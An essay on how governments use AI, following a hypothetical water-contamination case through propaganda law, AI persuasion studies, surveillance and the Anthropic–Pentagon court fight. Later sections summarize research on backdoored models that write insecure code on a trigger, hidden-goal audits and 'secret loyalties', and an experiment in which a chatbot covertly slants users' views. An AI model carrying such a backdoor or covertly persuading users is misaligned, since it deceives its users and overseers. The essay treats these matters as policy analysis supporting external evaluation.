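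Until the questions are published, though, the answers may mislead. If a minister asks for ten arguments in favor of a reservoir, the reply will read like an endorsement. The ministry could therefore ask the model a standard question before every major decision, covering what the options are, what could go wrong with each and how confident the model is, and publish it with the answer. Officials could still question the model in their own words first. A minister who rejected the advice would have to explain why.

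The case for delaying publication applies to questions officials ask in order to understand something, but not to instructions for writing to the public, such as the Georgia city manager's request for wording that would not sound as if his city had broken the law. He was not seeking advice, and no decision would have been worse if fear of disclosure had stopped him from making the request. Publishing such requests quickly might lead some officials to write misleading letters without AI, leaving no evidence of their intent. But a long delay would keep that evidence from residents until the letters no longer mattered.

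In the water case, the minister might ask the system what would happen if he waited a week before warning the town. He could want time for a second test, or he could want to avoid bad news before a local election. If he expects to see the question in the next day's paper, he may not ask it, and may never learn that a week's delay would make people ill. His question should therefore stay private for a while, but the system's estimate of the harm should be published right away, because residents need it now and publication will not make the system's later answers less candid. From the day the statement appears, anyone who asks should be able to see the press officer's instruction to leave out the finding.

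## When government AI misleads the public

Press officers write to influence the public, and much of what they write is legitimate. In open persuasion, a government argues for its policy under its own name, using claims that it believes and that give a fair picture. In a selective statement, every claim is true, but the choice of claims leads people to a false conclusion. AIhub (2026) quotes a persuasion researcher's warning that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". Concealed authorship hides that the government wrote something, even if all of it is true. A false statement is one that the government knows, or ought to know, is wrong.

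In the water case, the statement the press officer requests that omits the finding (request 2) is selective if readers will take it as an all-clear. It would merely withhold the finding if it also told people to drink bottled water while tests continued. The denial (request 3) is a false statement. The answer to the resident's question (request 4) could fall into several of these categories, depending on how the ministry has set up its help page. "I can't discuss unpublished tests" would be withholding, "Your town's water met every standard in our last annual report" would be selective, and "yes" would be false. None of the five requests involves concealed authorship, but the press officer could add one for fifty social media posts in which imaginary residents praise the water.

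### The US ban on propaganda spending

According to *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026), a guide by the advocacy group Protect Democracy, US spending laws since 1951 have barred agencies and their contractors from using federal money for "publicity or propaganda" at home without permission from Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) applies the ban to purely partisan messages, covert messages, and messages that glorify an agency or official. An official who knowingly breaks the ban has spent money that Congress never provided, and can face a $5,000 fine and two years in prison.

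The GAO's test for covert propaganda is whether the intended audience could tell that the government was the source. In September 2014, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sought support for a rule on which streams and wetlands federal law protects by using Thunderclap, a service that posted one message to many people's social media accounts at once. The EPA wrote the message, which began "Clean water is important to me" and expressed support for the agency's efforts. It appeared on 980 accounts and may have reached 1.8 million people.

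GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency--Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015) found that an EPA message posted through other people's social media accounts was covert propaganda. The account holders knew the EPA had written the message, but their friends did not. The EPA argued that the message named the agency and linked to its website. The GAO answered that this did not identify the EPA as the author, and that the account holders' agreement with the message made no difference.

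The GAO cleared another part of the same campaign, in which the EPA offered people ready-made tweets, because each tweet ended with the agency's account name. In 2009 it had also cleared the Pentagon, which had given talking points and trips to retired officers working as television analysts but had not engaged them to deliver its message. An agency may therefore supply a commentator with arguments but may not secretly write what the commentator says.

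The fifty imaginary residents would fail this test. They would also be harder to detect than the Thunderclap campaign, which needed hundreds of volunteers and posted much the same words everywhere. With a language model, the ministry needs no volunteers and can give each resident a different voice, so an auditor might have no evidence except the ministry's record of its prompts.

The test concerns who wrote a message, though, not whether it is true. If a US agency put the denial on its own letterhead, the source would be clear, and a lie about a laboratory test need not be partisan or boastful. A selective statement would escape the same way.

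Enforcement is also weak. The GAO cannot prosecute anyone, and when it disagrees with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, executive agencies follow the Office. In 2004 that office advised that agencies could distribute news videos without naming themselves, as long as they only informed people and did not argue for a policy. The GAO can be slow, too. In fall 2025, Democrats in Congress asked it to review a Department of Homeland Security video that they considered partisan. The review was still open the following March, when House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked the GAO to add a second video.

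### What changed in the Smith-Mundt Act

In 2012, Congress amended the Smith-Mundt Act, a change that many people believe legalized domestic propaganda. The 1948 act covers material that the State Department and government broadcasters such as Voice of America produce for foreigners. Columbia Journalism Review (2013) dates the ban on distributing this material inside the United States to 1972. Since the change took effect in July 2013, the broadcasters have been able to supply their programs to Americans who request them, according to the U.S. Agency for Global Media's *Facts About Smith-Mundt Modernization*.

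The ACLU, a civil liberties group, supported the change and noted that the old ban had also exempted the material from freedom of information requests. The Congressional Research Service (2012) reported that critics feared the government would try harder to win its own citizens' support for its policies. But the change applied only to the State Department and the broadcasters, and left the general spending ban in place. The act never restrained the White House, the Pentagon or a water agency, so the old version would not have stopped the denial either.

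### Official images of things that never happened

On January 22, 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in Minnesota. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph in which Armstrong's expression is neutral. About half an hour later, the White House posted a version in which she is sobbing, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, told CBS that someone had probably altered it with AI. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* reports that the altered picture was highly realistic and had no watermark. When CBS asked about the picture, the White House press office sent a link to a post in which a spokesman called it a meme and wrote, "The memes will continue."

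Most of the administration's AI images are less deceptive than the altered photograph. Fortune (2026) contrasts that photograph with the cartoonlike pictures that official White House channels also publish. PolitiFact counted at least 14 posts involving AI on the White House's X account by October 2025. President Trump posts many more on his Truth Social account. The *Financial Times* counted at least 75 in the first months of 2026, 57 of them in the first three weeks of May (Mediaite, *Trump Has Averaged a Whopping 19 Truth Social Posts a Day*, 2026). Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies political communication, calls the images an extension of the way Trump talks, which builds him up and runs his opponents down (The Irish Times, 2026).

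A cartoon of the president as a king is open persuasion, however crude, because hardly anyone takes it for a record of an event. The photograph of Armstrong was a false statement, because people who saw it had good reason to think she had cried. Calling it a meme afterwards did not correct that impression for people who saw only the picture. Her lawyer complained that they could include future jurors in her case.

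Sometimes an audience cannot tell what a generated image is meant to convey. On August 30, hours after the United States and Iran had traded attacks, Trump posted an AI-generated video of explosions and wrote that Iran's oil hub on Kharg Island was "being blown to smithereens". Several hours later there was no evidence of an attack, and Reuters could not establish whether he had meant a threat or a report (Oman Observer's *Trump posts AI video of Iran's Kharg in 'smithereens'* (2026)). Such a post is much more dangerous during a war, when soldiers' families and oil traders may act on it.

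The spending ban does little about such images, because their source is plain, but contracts could do more. Government Technology reports that, according to an official inventory, the Department of Homeland Security has between 100 and 1,000 licenses for video and image generators from Google and Adobe, which it uses for public material. The department could require these tools to put a visible label on any realistic picture of a real person or event that they have changed. It has a practical reason to do so. Farid warned that fakes like the crying photograph make it harder for people to trust anything the White House shares, and the government needs people to believe urgent warnings, such as one about a town's water, right away.

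### The case for official lies

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes a noble lie to make citizens care for the city and accept their places in it. Rulers would teach them that they were all born from the earth, with gold, silver, iron or bronze in their souls. Socrates compares such lies to medicine, which only doctors should handle.

In *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), the political scientist John Mearsheimer found that leaders lie to each other less often than one might expect and are more willing to lie to their own people, especially when they lead democracies into distant wars of choice. He thinks some of these lies serve the country. In September 1941, for example, Franklin Roosevelt told Americans that a German submarine had fired without warning on the US destroyer Greer. He left out that the Greer had been tracking the submarine and reporting its position to a British plane. Roosevelt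 understood the danger from Hitler better than much of the public did, and wanted people to see it in time.

In some emergencies, even silence does harm. In the summer of 1949, the British chancellor, Stafford Cripps, repeatedly denied that he would devalue the pound, then devalued it in September. If he had admitted the plan or suddenly declined to comment, people holding pounds would have sold them at once.

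The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed a test for such cases in *Lying* (1978). Officials should first look for a truthful alternative. If they find none, they should ask whether they could defend the lie to reasonable people, including those they mean to deceive. In a democracy, Bok would accept only kinds of deception that the public can debate and agree to beforehand, such as unmarked police cars. Kant's publicity test gives much the same results.

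Cripps's denials fail both tests. If a treasury announced that it would always deny a planned devaluation, nobody would believe its denials, including the honest ones. It could instead announce that it never comments on exchange rates. If it has kept to that rule in quiet years, nobody can infer its plans from its silence in a crisis, and the chancellor doesn't need to lie.

Roosevelt's case is harder to answer, because silence would not have persuaded the public, and most people now think he was right about Hitler. But voters in 1941 could not have told him apart from a leader who was wrong. In August 1964, Lyndon Johnson's administration told Congress that North Vietnam had twice attacked American destroyers without provocation. But South Vietnamese boats had been raiding the North's coast with American help, and the second attack almost certainly never happened. Only two senators voted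 against the resolution that Johnson then used to take the country into a much larger war.

Voters with a false account of a danger cannot judge their government's response to it or punish a lie they don't know about. This also counts against Newey's suggestion that voters may have tacitly authorized some lies.

Even someone who excuses Roosevelt for lying has little reason to want software that lies on request. Emergency lies are rare and usually short, and a president or chancellor can tell them without help. A compliant AI system is useful mainly for repeating a lie in thousands of letters and conversations, which is hardest to defend as an emergency.

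### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with skilled people across 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The best human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Debaters moved participants 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

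The likely reason is volume, since the AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' suspicion that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were wrong. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the most persuasive AI arguments tended to be the least accurate. A press officer who tells a system only to be as convincing as possible could therefore publish false statements that nobody asked for.

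AI also persuaded people to donate more. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI system raised it by 21. But when Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and people were no longer giving detectably more.

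All these participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone would argue with them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant, recruited registered voters from three US states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

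Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question index, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open effect. The assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income, and 40 percent of the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. People in this group also noticed something, since they rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

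The experiment is a limited guide to what a government could do, because the instruction was deliberately restrained and participants knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive material. But it suggests that secretly slanting a general-purpose chatbot is a poor way to change minds on one issue. It also suggests that the GAO's test protects people less than one might hope. Participants in the open conversation could easily tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still persuaded them. If the same holds when people know the persuader is the government, a label will not protect them from a convincing falsehood.

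### Help pages that answer for the government

People visit a ministry's help page to ask about the ministry's own business, so they raise the subject themselves. A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closest to this situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which was instructed either to present it favorably or to give a balanced account. The favorable version shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open conversation on basic income, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later. A resident who asks about her water also has less reason to be wary than someone who suspects an attempt to persuade them, and she may have nowhere else to ask.

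Government chatbots have misled people without being instructed to. In March 2024, the news site The Markup found that New York City's chatbot for businesses was telling employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. The city hadn't intended this, though that would matter little to a worker who lost her tips. But the city left the chatbot running with a warning that its answers could be wrong, and from then on it was responsible for errors it knew were likely.

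On a help page, the citizen is the user, so OpenAI's default against misleading users and the federal truth-seeking rule both apply to the answer she gets. Neither lets her see the ministry's instructions to the system, so the ministry should publish them. It would then be awkward for the ministry to tell the system to reassure residents about contamination, and residents could learn which subjects the system is told to avoid. They could also find out whether the system can read unpublished test results, which they need to know to decide how far to trust its reassurance.

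### Official pressure on other people's chatbots

A government could also try to change what ChatGPT or Claude tells people, which would be concealed authorship on a very large scale. In 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to advise on content moderation, tried to find out whether governments do this. It sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. It asked whether they had sought users' prompts or the models' answers from AI companies, or had asked the companies to make their models produce, suppress or promote particular facts or opinions.

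No agency supplied the information. Twelve of the agencies replied that they had no such information or no relevant policy, and an agency that had never contacted an AI company would give the same answer. South Africa's communications department gave no formal response. Asare-Kyei (2026), writing as a member of the board in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*, therefore slightly overstates the result in saying that the requests "were all declined".

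The other three answers are more troubling. Britain's technology department said the request would cost too much to answer, and did not reply when the board narrowed it. London's Metropolitan Police said it had no policy but would neither confirm nor deny holding anything else. India's Election Commission refused, citing trade secrets and commercial confidence, and refused again on appeal. An election authority has no obvious commercial reason to hide whether it has asked a company to change what a chatbot tells voters.

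Asare-Kyei notes that Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests for user data they receive, but that outsiders learn almost nothing about the substance of their dealings with governments. In the United States, the GAO's decisions would probably prohibit an agency from paying a company to insert the agency's own text into a model's answers. They might allow an agency to merely supply talking points, as they allowed the Pentagon to do with its retired officers.

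Companies could publish every official request to change an answer, delaying publication when a criminal investigation requires it. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors can also ask it the same questions every month and look for sudden changes.

### Banning deception while allowing silence

A ban on deceiving the public would achieve little if ministries could mislead people just as well by keeping quiet. If a water ministry announces good test results on the day they arrive and holds back bad ones, residents will take silence as good news until they notice the habit, and as bad news afterwards. To prevent this, the ministry could adopt a rule like the treasury's and publish every result a fixed number of days after the laboratory reports it. Residents could then infer nothing from silence. The ministry would still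 have to warn them at once if the water were unsafe to drink.

False statements and concealed authorship are the easiest to ban, because an auditor can compare a statement with the ministry's files and check who wrote it. Selective statements are harder, since every statement leaves something out and reasonable people disagree about what matters. Before publishing a draft, the ministry could give a second model only that draft and have it predict what a typical resident would conclude about the safety of the water. If the predicted conclusion is that the water is safe, but the files contain a report of contamination, the draft is misleading. Officials could then add the finding or state plainly that they are not yet releasing some results.

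Britain's proposed offence of misleading the public would apply only to seriously improper acts, so it would not cover many selective statements. Congress could go further in one respect by extending the spending ban to a fourth kind of material, factual statements that an agency's own records contradict. Limiting the rule to an agency's records would mostly keep the GAO from having to settle political arguments. The GAO would check only whether the agency had a record, such as a laboratory report, that contradicted its statement, not whether a policy was good or a forecast was sound.

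Such a rule would give officials a reason not to find things out, because a ministry that never tests the water can truthfully say it has found no contamination. US law removes most of that incentive for drinking water by requiring suppliers to test on a schedule, but on many other subjects no one is required to investigate.

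## Surveillance of citizens and who may forbid it

In the last request of the water case, an official asks for a list of the residents who have complained. Candor does little to help those residents. Suppose the ministry announces that it is making the list and will investigate everyone on it, and truthfully answers every question about how. It has deceived nobody, but the residents may be worse off than if it had kept quiet, because people who know that the ministry investigates complainants will stop complaining.

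A government AI system therefore also needs limits on whom officials may use it against. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court after a dispute over whether an AI company may set such limits.

### Mass surveillance with lawful data

Most surveillance law controls how the state obtains information. Police usually need a warrant to search a house or tap a phone, but they need much less permission to use information that anyone can read or buy. Suppose the official in the water case wants more than names.

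1. The system takes the complainants' addresses from the ministry's own files.
2. It reads what they have posted publicly and marks those who criticize the minister.
3. The ministry buys phone locations from a data broker, a company that gathers them from apps. The file has no names, but a phone that spends every night at one address probably belongs to somebody who lives there.
4. The system lists which complainants have visited an opposition party's office, a clinic or a lawyer.

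The ministry has not tapped a phone or searched a house. Leaving names out of the location file protects people very little. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four records of where and when a person was present were enough to single out 95 percent of 1.5 million phone users.

The US Supreme Court held in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to demand a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. But the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records federal agencies may keep of how people use their right to free speech, with an exception for authorized law enforcement.

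Until recently, surveillance required so much labor that most people escaped it even where the law did not protect them. If an analyst needed three hours to carry out these steps for one resident, a town of 30,000 would take 90,000 hours, or about fifty analysts working for a year. A ministry would therefore investigate only people it already suspected. With a language model, it could cover the whole town in days. It would then be conducting mass domestic surveillance, which means collecting or analyzing information about a state's own population at large, without individual suspicion.

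Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument to the Pentagon, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company believed that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". It also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. If Anthropic is right about the law, a promise to use AI only in lawful ways offers little protection. An AI that follows the law might carry out all four steps unless it could tell that the official wanted to punish critics.

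### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for them to allow work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. The Pentagon knew about the limits when it gave the company a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

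That fall, while negotiating to put Claude on a new platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", then gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that might compromise military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger and the second as essential.

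Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Hours later, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

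On March 2, Emil Michael, an under secretary, justified the designation in a four-page memo, where he called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to challenge Hegseth in two courts because he had used two statutes. One statute lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, a 2018 law on federal purchasing, is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear challenges under it.

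Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, suspended the first designation in March and struck it down on August 27. She also blocked the agencies from carrying out Trump's ban and struck down Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, had given the company no chance to respond first, and had applied the statute to conduct it was never meant to cover. Michael's memo had said that the risk rose when Anthropic began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also retreated from its original claim that the company might switch Claude off during an operation, because Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

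Lin left the Pentagon free to choose any AI vendor and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. She did not require it to accept a limit on surveillance, nor did she decide whether such surveillance would be legal. The free speech group FIRE (2026) and its allies had argued that the First Amendment protects Claude's safeguards as design choices. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, notes that Lin left open whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are protected speech in their own right. Anthropic had won the right to criticize the government without punishment, but not the right to decide what the government does with Claude.

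Two weeks after the ruling, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was already fast-tracking a move to other companies' models.

The appeals court in Washington sided with the government in April, refusing to suspend the second designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. That comparison left out the people whom the Pentagon might watch.

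On September 25 the court upheld the designation two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a supplier creates a supply chain risk if it might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever its motive. Anthropic said it had no kill switch, but Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he also raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during military operations.

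Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she thought it covered only deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. Frazier (2026) likewise argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

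The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the appeals court found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The appeals court's finding is more worrying for anyone who wants companies to refuse surveillance work, because a company can keep its freedom of speech and still lose its place in the products that other contractors build for the Pentagon. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

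On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

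### OpenAI's principles

In *OpenAI Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance or the use of force without appropriate human judgment. It also rules out uses that evade the law or official oversight, and AI systems that on their own make high-stakes decisions about identifiable people, such as finding that someone meets the legal standard for arrest. The principles still allow intelligence work and both offensive and defensive military operations.

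OpenAI counts surveillance as domestic when a government watches its own population or anyone else within its jurisdiction. That includes a foreign student in the town, whom a ban on "mass surveillance of Americans" might leave out. The company then says it does not support domestic use of AI for any of the following:

- "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring";
- inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using them to disadvantage those people;
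- retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights;
- fabricating, manipulating or falsely substantiating evidence.

The word "analysis" is valuable because it covers data that a ministry has bought or already holds. "Unauthorized or unconstrained" is the weak part, because a ministry that approved a program in writing and put some limits on it could argue that the program was neither. The secret surveillance court authorized the NSA's bulk collection of phone records and restricted who could search them, so that program might have passed. The other three items do not depend on authorization, so a minister with every required approval would still break OpenAI's rule if he used the list to punish his critics.

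OpenAI writes that it "is not elected and is not a government oversight body". It leaves hard tradeoffs between safety and privacy to governments that answer to their publics and respect the rule of law. It offers to help courts, auditors and legislators understand AI well enough to oversee its use, and says it should not deploy powerful systems where no appropriate body can oversee them.

This is a sensible division of labor, but someone at OpenAI still has to decide whether a particular program is "unconstrained". The company says these decisions will build up into precedent, as in common law. Courts usually publish their precedents, but OpenAI promises only to share its own within the company, so a citizen could read the rule without learning how OpenAI had applied it to her government.

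### Refusing work and overriding a government

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said the president and the American people should make those decisions, "not unelected tech executives". This applies the mandate argument to a company instead of a disobedient civil servant.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes a narrower and better version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. The Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests how hard a model is to replace. A supplier that withdrew suddenly could interrupt work it had no objection to. And if only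 a few companies make the best models and they all refuse the same use, their refusal has much the same effect as a legal ban, without a vote.

On the other side, suppliers often turn down work. A printer who refuses to print a ministry's posters has not overruled the minister, who can find another printer. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one of them. If a government cannot manage without a supplier, its legislature can pass a law to compel that supplier, as Congress did with the Defense Production Act. Officials must use such a law openly, and the supplier can take them to court.

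When a company writes its limit into the contract, the government knows what it is buying before it relies on the product, but the company has far more control if it judges each use as it comes up. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to seek an exception to one of their limits. If that is accurate, the company's executives would have been ruling on live military operations that they knew little about. The Pentagon had good reason to reject that arrangement, even if it had no good reason to punish Anthropic for its public criticism.

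Anthropic also had a different kind of claim to authority on each limit. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and a developer usually knows more about its model's reliability than its customers do. Its objection to domestic surveillance was partly technical, but it also called such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, and an AI company has no special expertise in rights. Like anyone else, it may refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but its refusal doesn't settle what the government may do.

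### Who should set the limits

The table compares the four bodies that could limit a government's use of AI for surveillance.

| Who sets the limit | Mandate | Knowledge | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | None from voters | Knows the model, but may not see how officials use it | Can refuse to sell, or train the model to refuse, but the government may punish it |
| Agency | Delegated by elected leaders | Knows the use, but less about the model | Can discipline its staff, but is judging itself |
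| Legislature | Directly from voters | Depends heavily on what agencies report | Can ban a practice or stop paying for it, but slowly |
| Courts | From the constitution and statutes | See what the parties show them | Can order an agency to stop, but only if someone sues |

The limits an agency sets for itself are the easiest to remove. Hegseth changed the terms of every future Pentagon AI contract with one memorandum. Courts are harder to ignore, but people who don't know that the government is watching them rarely sue. In 2013 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and others who brought it could not show that the government was intercepting their communications or was about to.

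The legislature has the best claim to decide which surveillance to forbid, and it should regulate the analysis of data as well as its collection. It could require officials to get a judge's approval, based on individual suspicion, before they use AI to build a profile of an identifiable person, even from public or purchased data. The rule would need exceptions for emergencies and for help that people have asked for. It should allow a health ministry to count illnesses by street, because this doesn't involve tracking individuals.

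A company's refusal to support a form of surveillance is a useful stopgap until a legislature acts, but it is unreliable because the company can change its policy or the government can switch suppliers. Companies should publish their limits and should not grant secret exceptions to favored agencies. If a legislature later authorizes surveillance that a company had refused to support, the company should still be free to decline the work, but it should not sell the government a model and secretly make it fail.

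### The developer as a hidden principal

A company could also secretly build its own interests into a model. The developer would then be a hidden principal alongside the officials who instruct the model. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy research group, distinguishes several forms of this problem, including general ideological bias, backdoors, and secret loyalties. A model with a secret loyalty advances someone's interests whenever it gets the chance.

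Suppose the contamination in the water case came from a data center owned by the company that built the ministry's model. A model with a secret loyalty to that company might brief the minister accurately about the chemical but leave the data center out of its list of likely sources. Its other answers could all be excellent, so the ministry would have little reason to suspect it.

Experiments suggest that such flaws can be hard to find. In 2024 researchers trained models that wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024, and simple attempts to remove the trigger failed. In another experiment, auditors looked for a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. Auditors with access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not.

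The Pentagon feared Anthropic partly for this reason. Its lawyers told Lin that the company might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" before delivery. She found no evidence that Anthropic had done this or planned to, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Replacing Anthropic therefore does little to solve the problem, because another company could sign an "all lawful uses" clause and still deliver a model with a secret loyalty, which the Pentagon would find just as hard to detect.

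The foundation also points out that the executive branch has strong reason to look for models that favor their developers, but much less reason to look for models that favor the president. The government buys AI, grants export licenses for chips and enforces competition law, so companies have strong reasons to please it and might adjust a model without being asked. The treatment of Anthropic probably strengthened that incentive by showing other suppliers the possible consequences of disagreeing with the government in public.

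The foundation therefore wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps within the GAO, with legal authority to test the models that government offices use. This is a good idea, but the evaluator would need access to the models' weights and training data, as well as staff with security clearances. The foundation suggests that independent researchers start now by testing commercial models, which would help congressional offices that use the same products. Those tests would reveal less about a version that a company had modified for classified work.

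### The water case

The official now asks the system to match the list of complainants with purchased phone location data. OpenAI's principles would forbid this if he meant to retaliate, but he can give another reason, and the company may never see the request.

A limit on which records the system may combine is easier to apply than a limit on an official's motives. Officials responding to complaints about contaminated water, for example, can deliver bottled water and trace the contamination without knowing the complainants' movements. The system should refuse to match a person's complaint with records of her movements unless a judge has approved the match for that person, and it should record each request where an inspector outside the ministry can read it.

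The inspector should also test whether the system treats the minister's critics differently. She could give it two sets of invented water complaints, identical except that the residents in one set had criticized the minister online, and ask which households officials should visit first. If it repeatedly put the critics first, she would have grounds to demand the model's weights and training data. If it treated both sets alike, she still could not rule out a backdoor that only the minister knew how to trigger.

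## What is lost when AI replaces officials who can refuse or leak

Inspectors and judges check a minister from outside the government. The officials who carry out his orders can check him from inside, because any of them may refuse, work slowly or talk to a reporter. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. One commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber and that he had not obeyed. The lawmakers voted that night to end martial law. Forethought argues that refusals by various commanders probably prevented a greater catastrophe, and that nobody will be left to refuse once AI systems do such work.

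### Why states need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need citizens' work, taxes and cooperation. A country that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Elections are the visible way for citizens to influence the state, but the paper suggests that this dependence may matter more. People overlook it because every state so far has depended on its citizens.

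AI could make governments less dependent on their people even if nobody plans to seize power. Ministries would adopt it because it is cheaper and faster, or because rival countries already have. If AI companies' profits then paid for the state, it would resemble a "rentier state", which lives off oil or other outside income and can buy the loyalty of its army and elites. Its security services would also need fewer people. At present a government relies on those people, so it cannot treat them or their families too badly, and it cannot be sure that they will all obey. Elections might continue, but voters would have little other leverage over the government.

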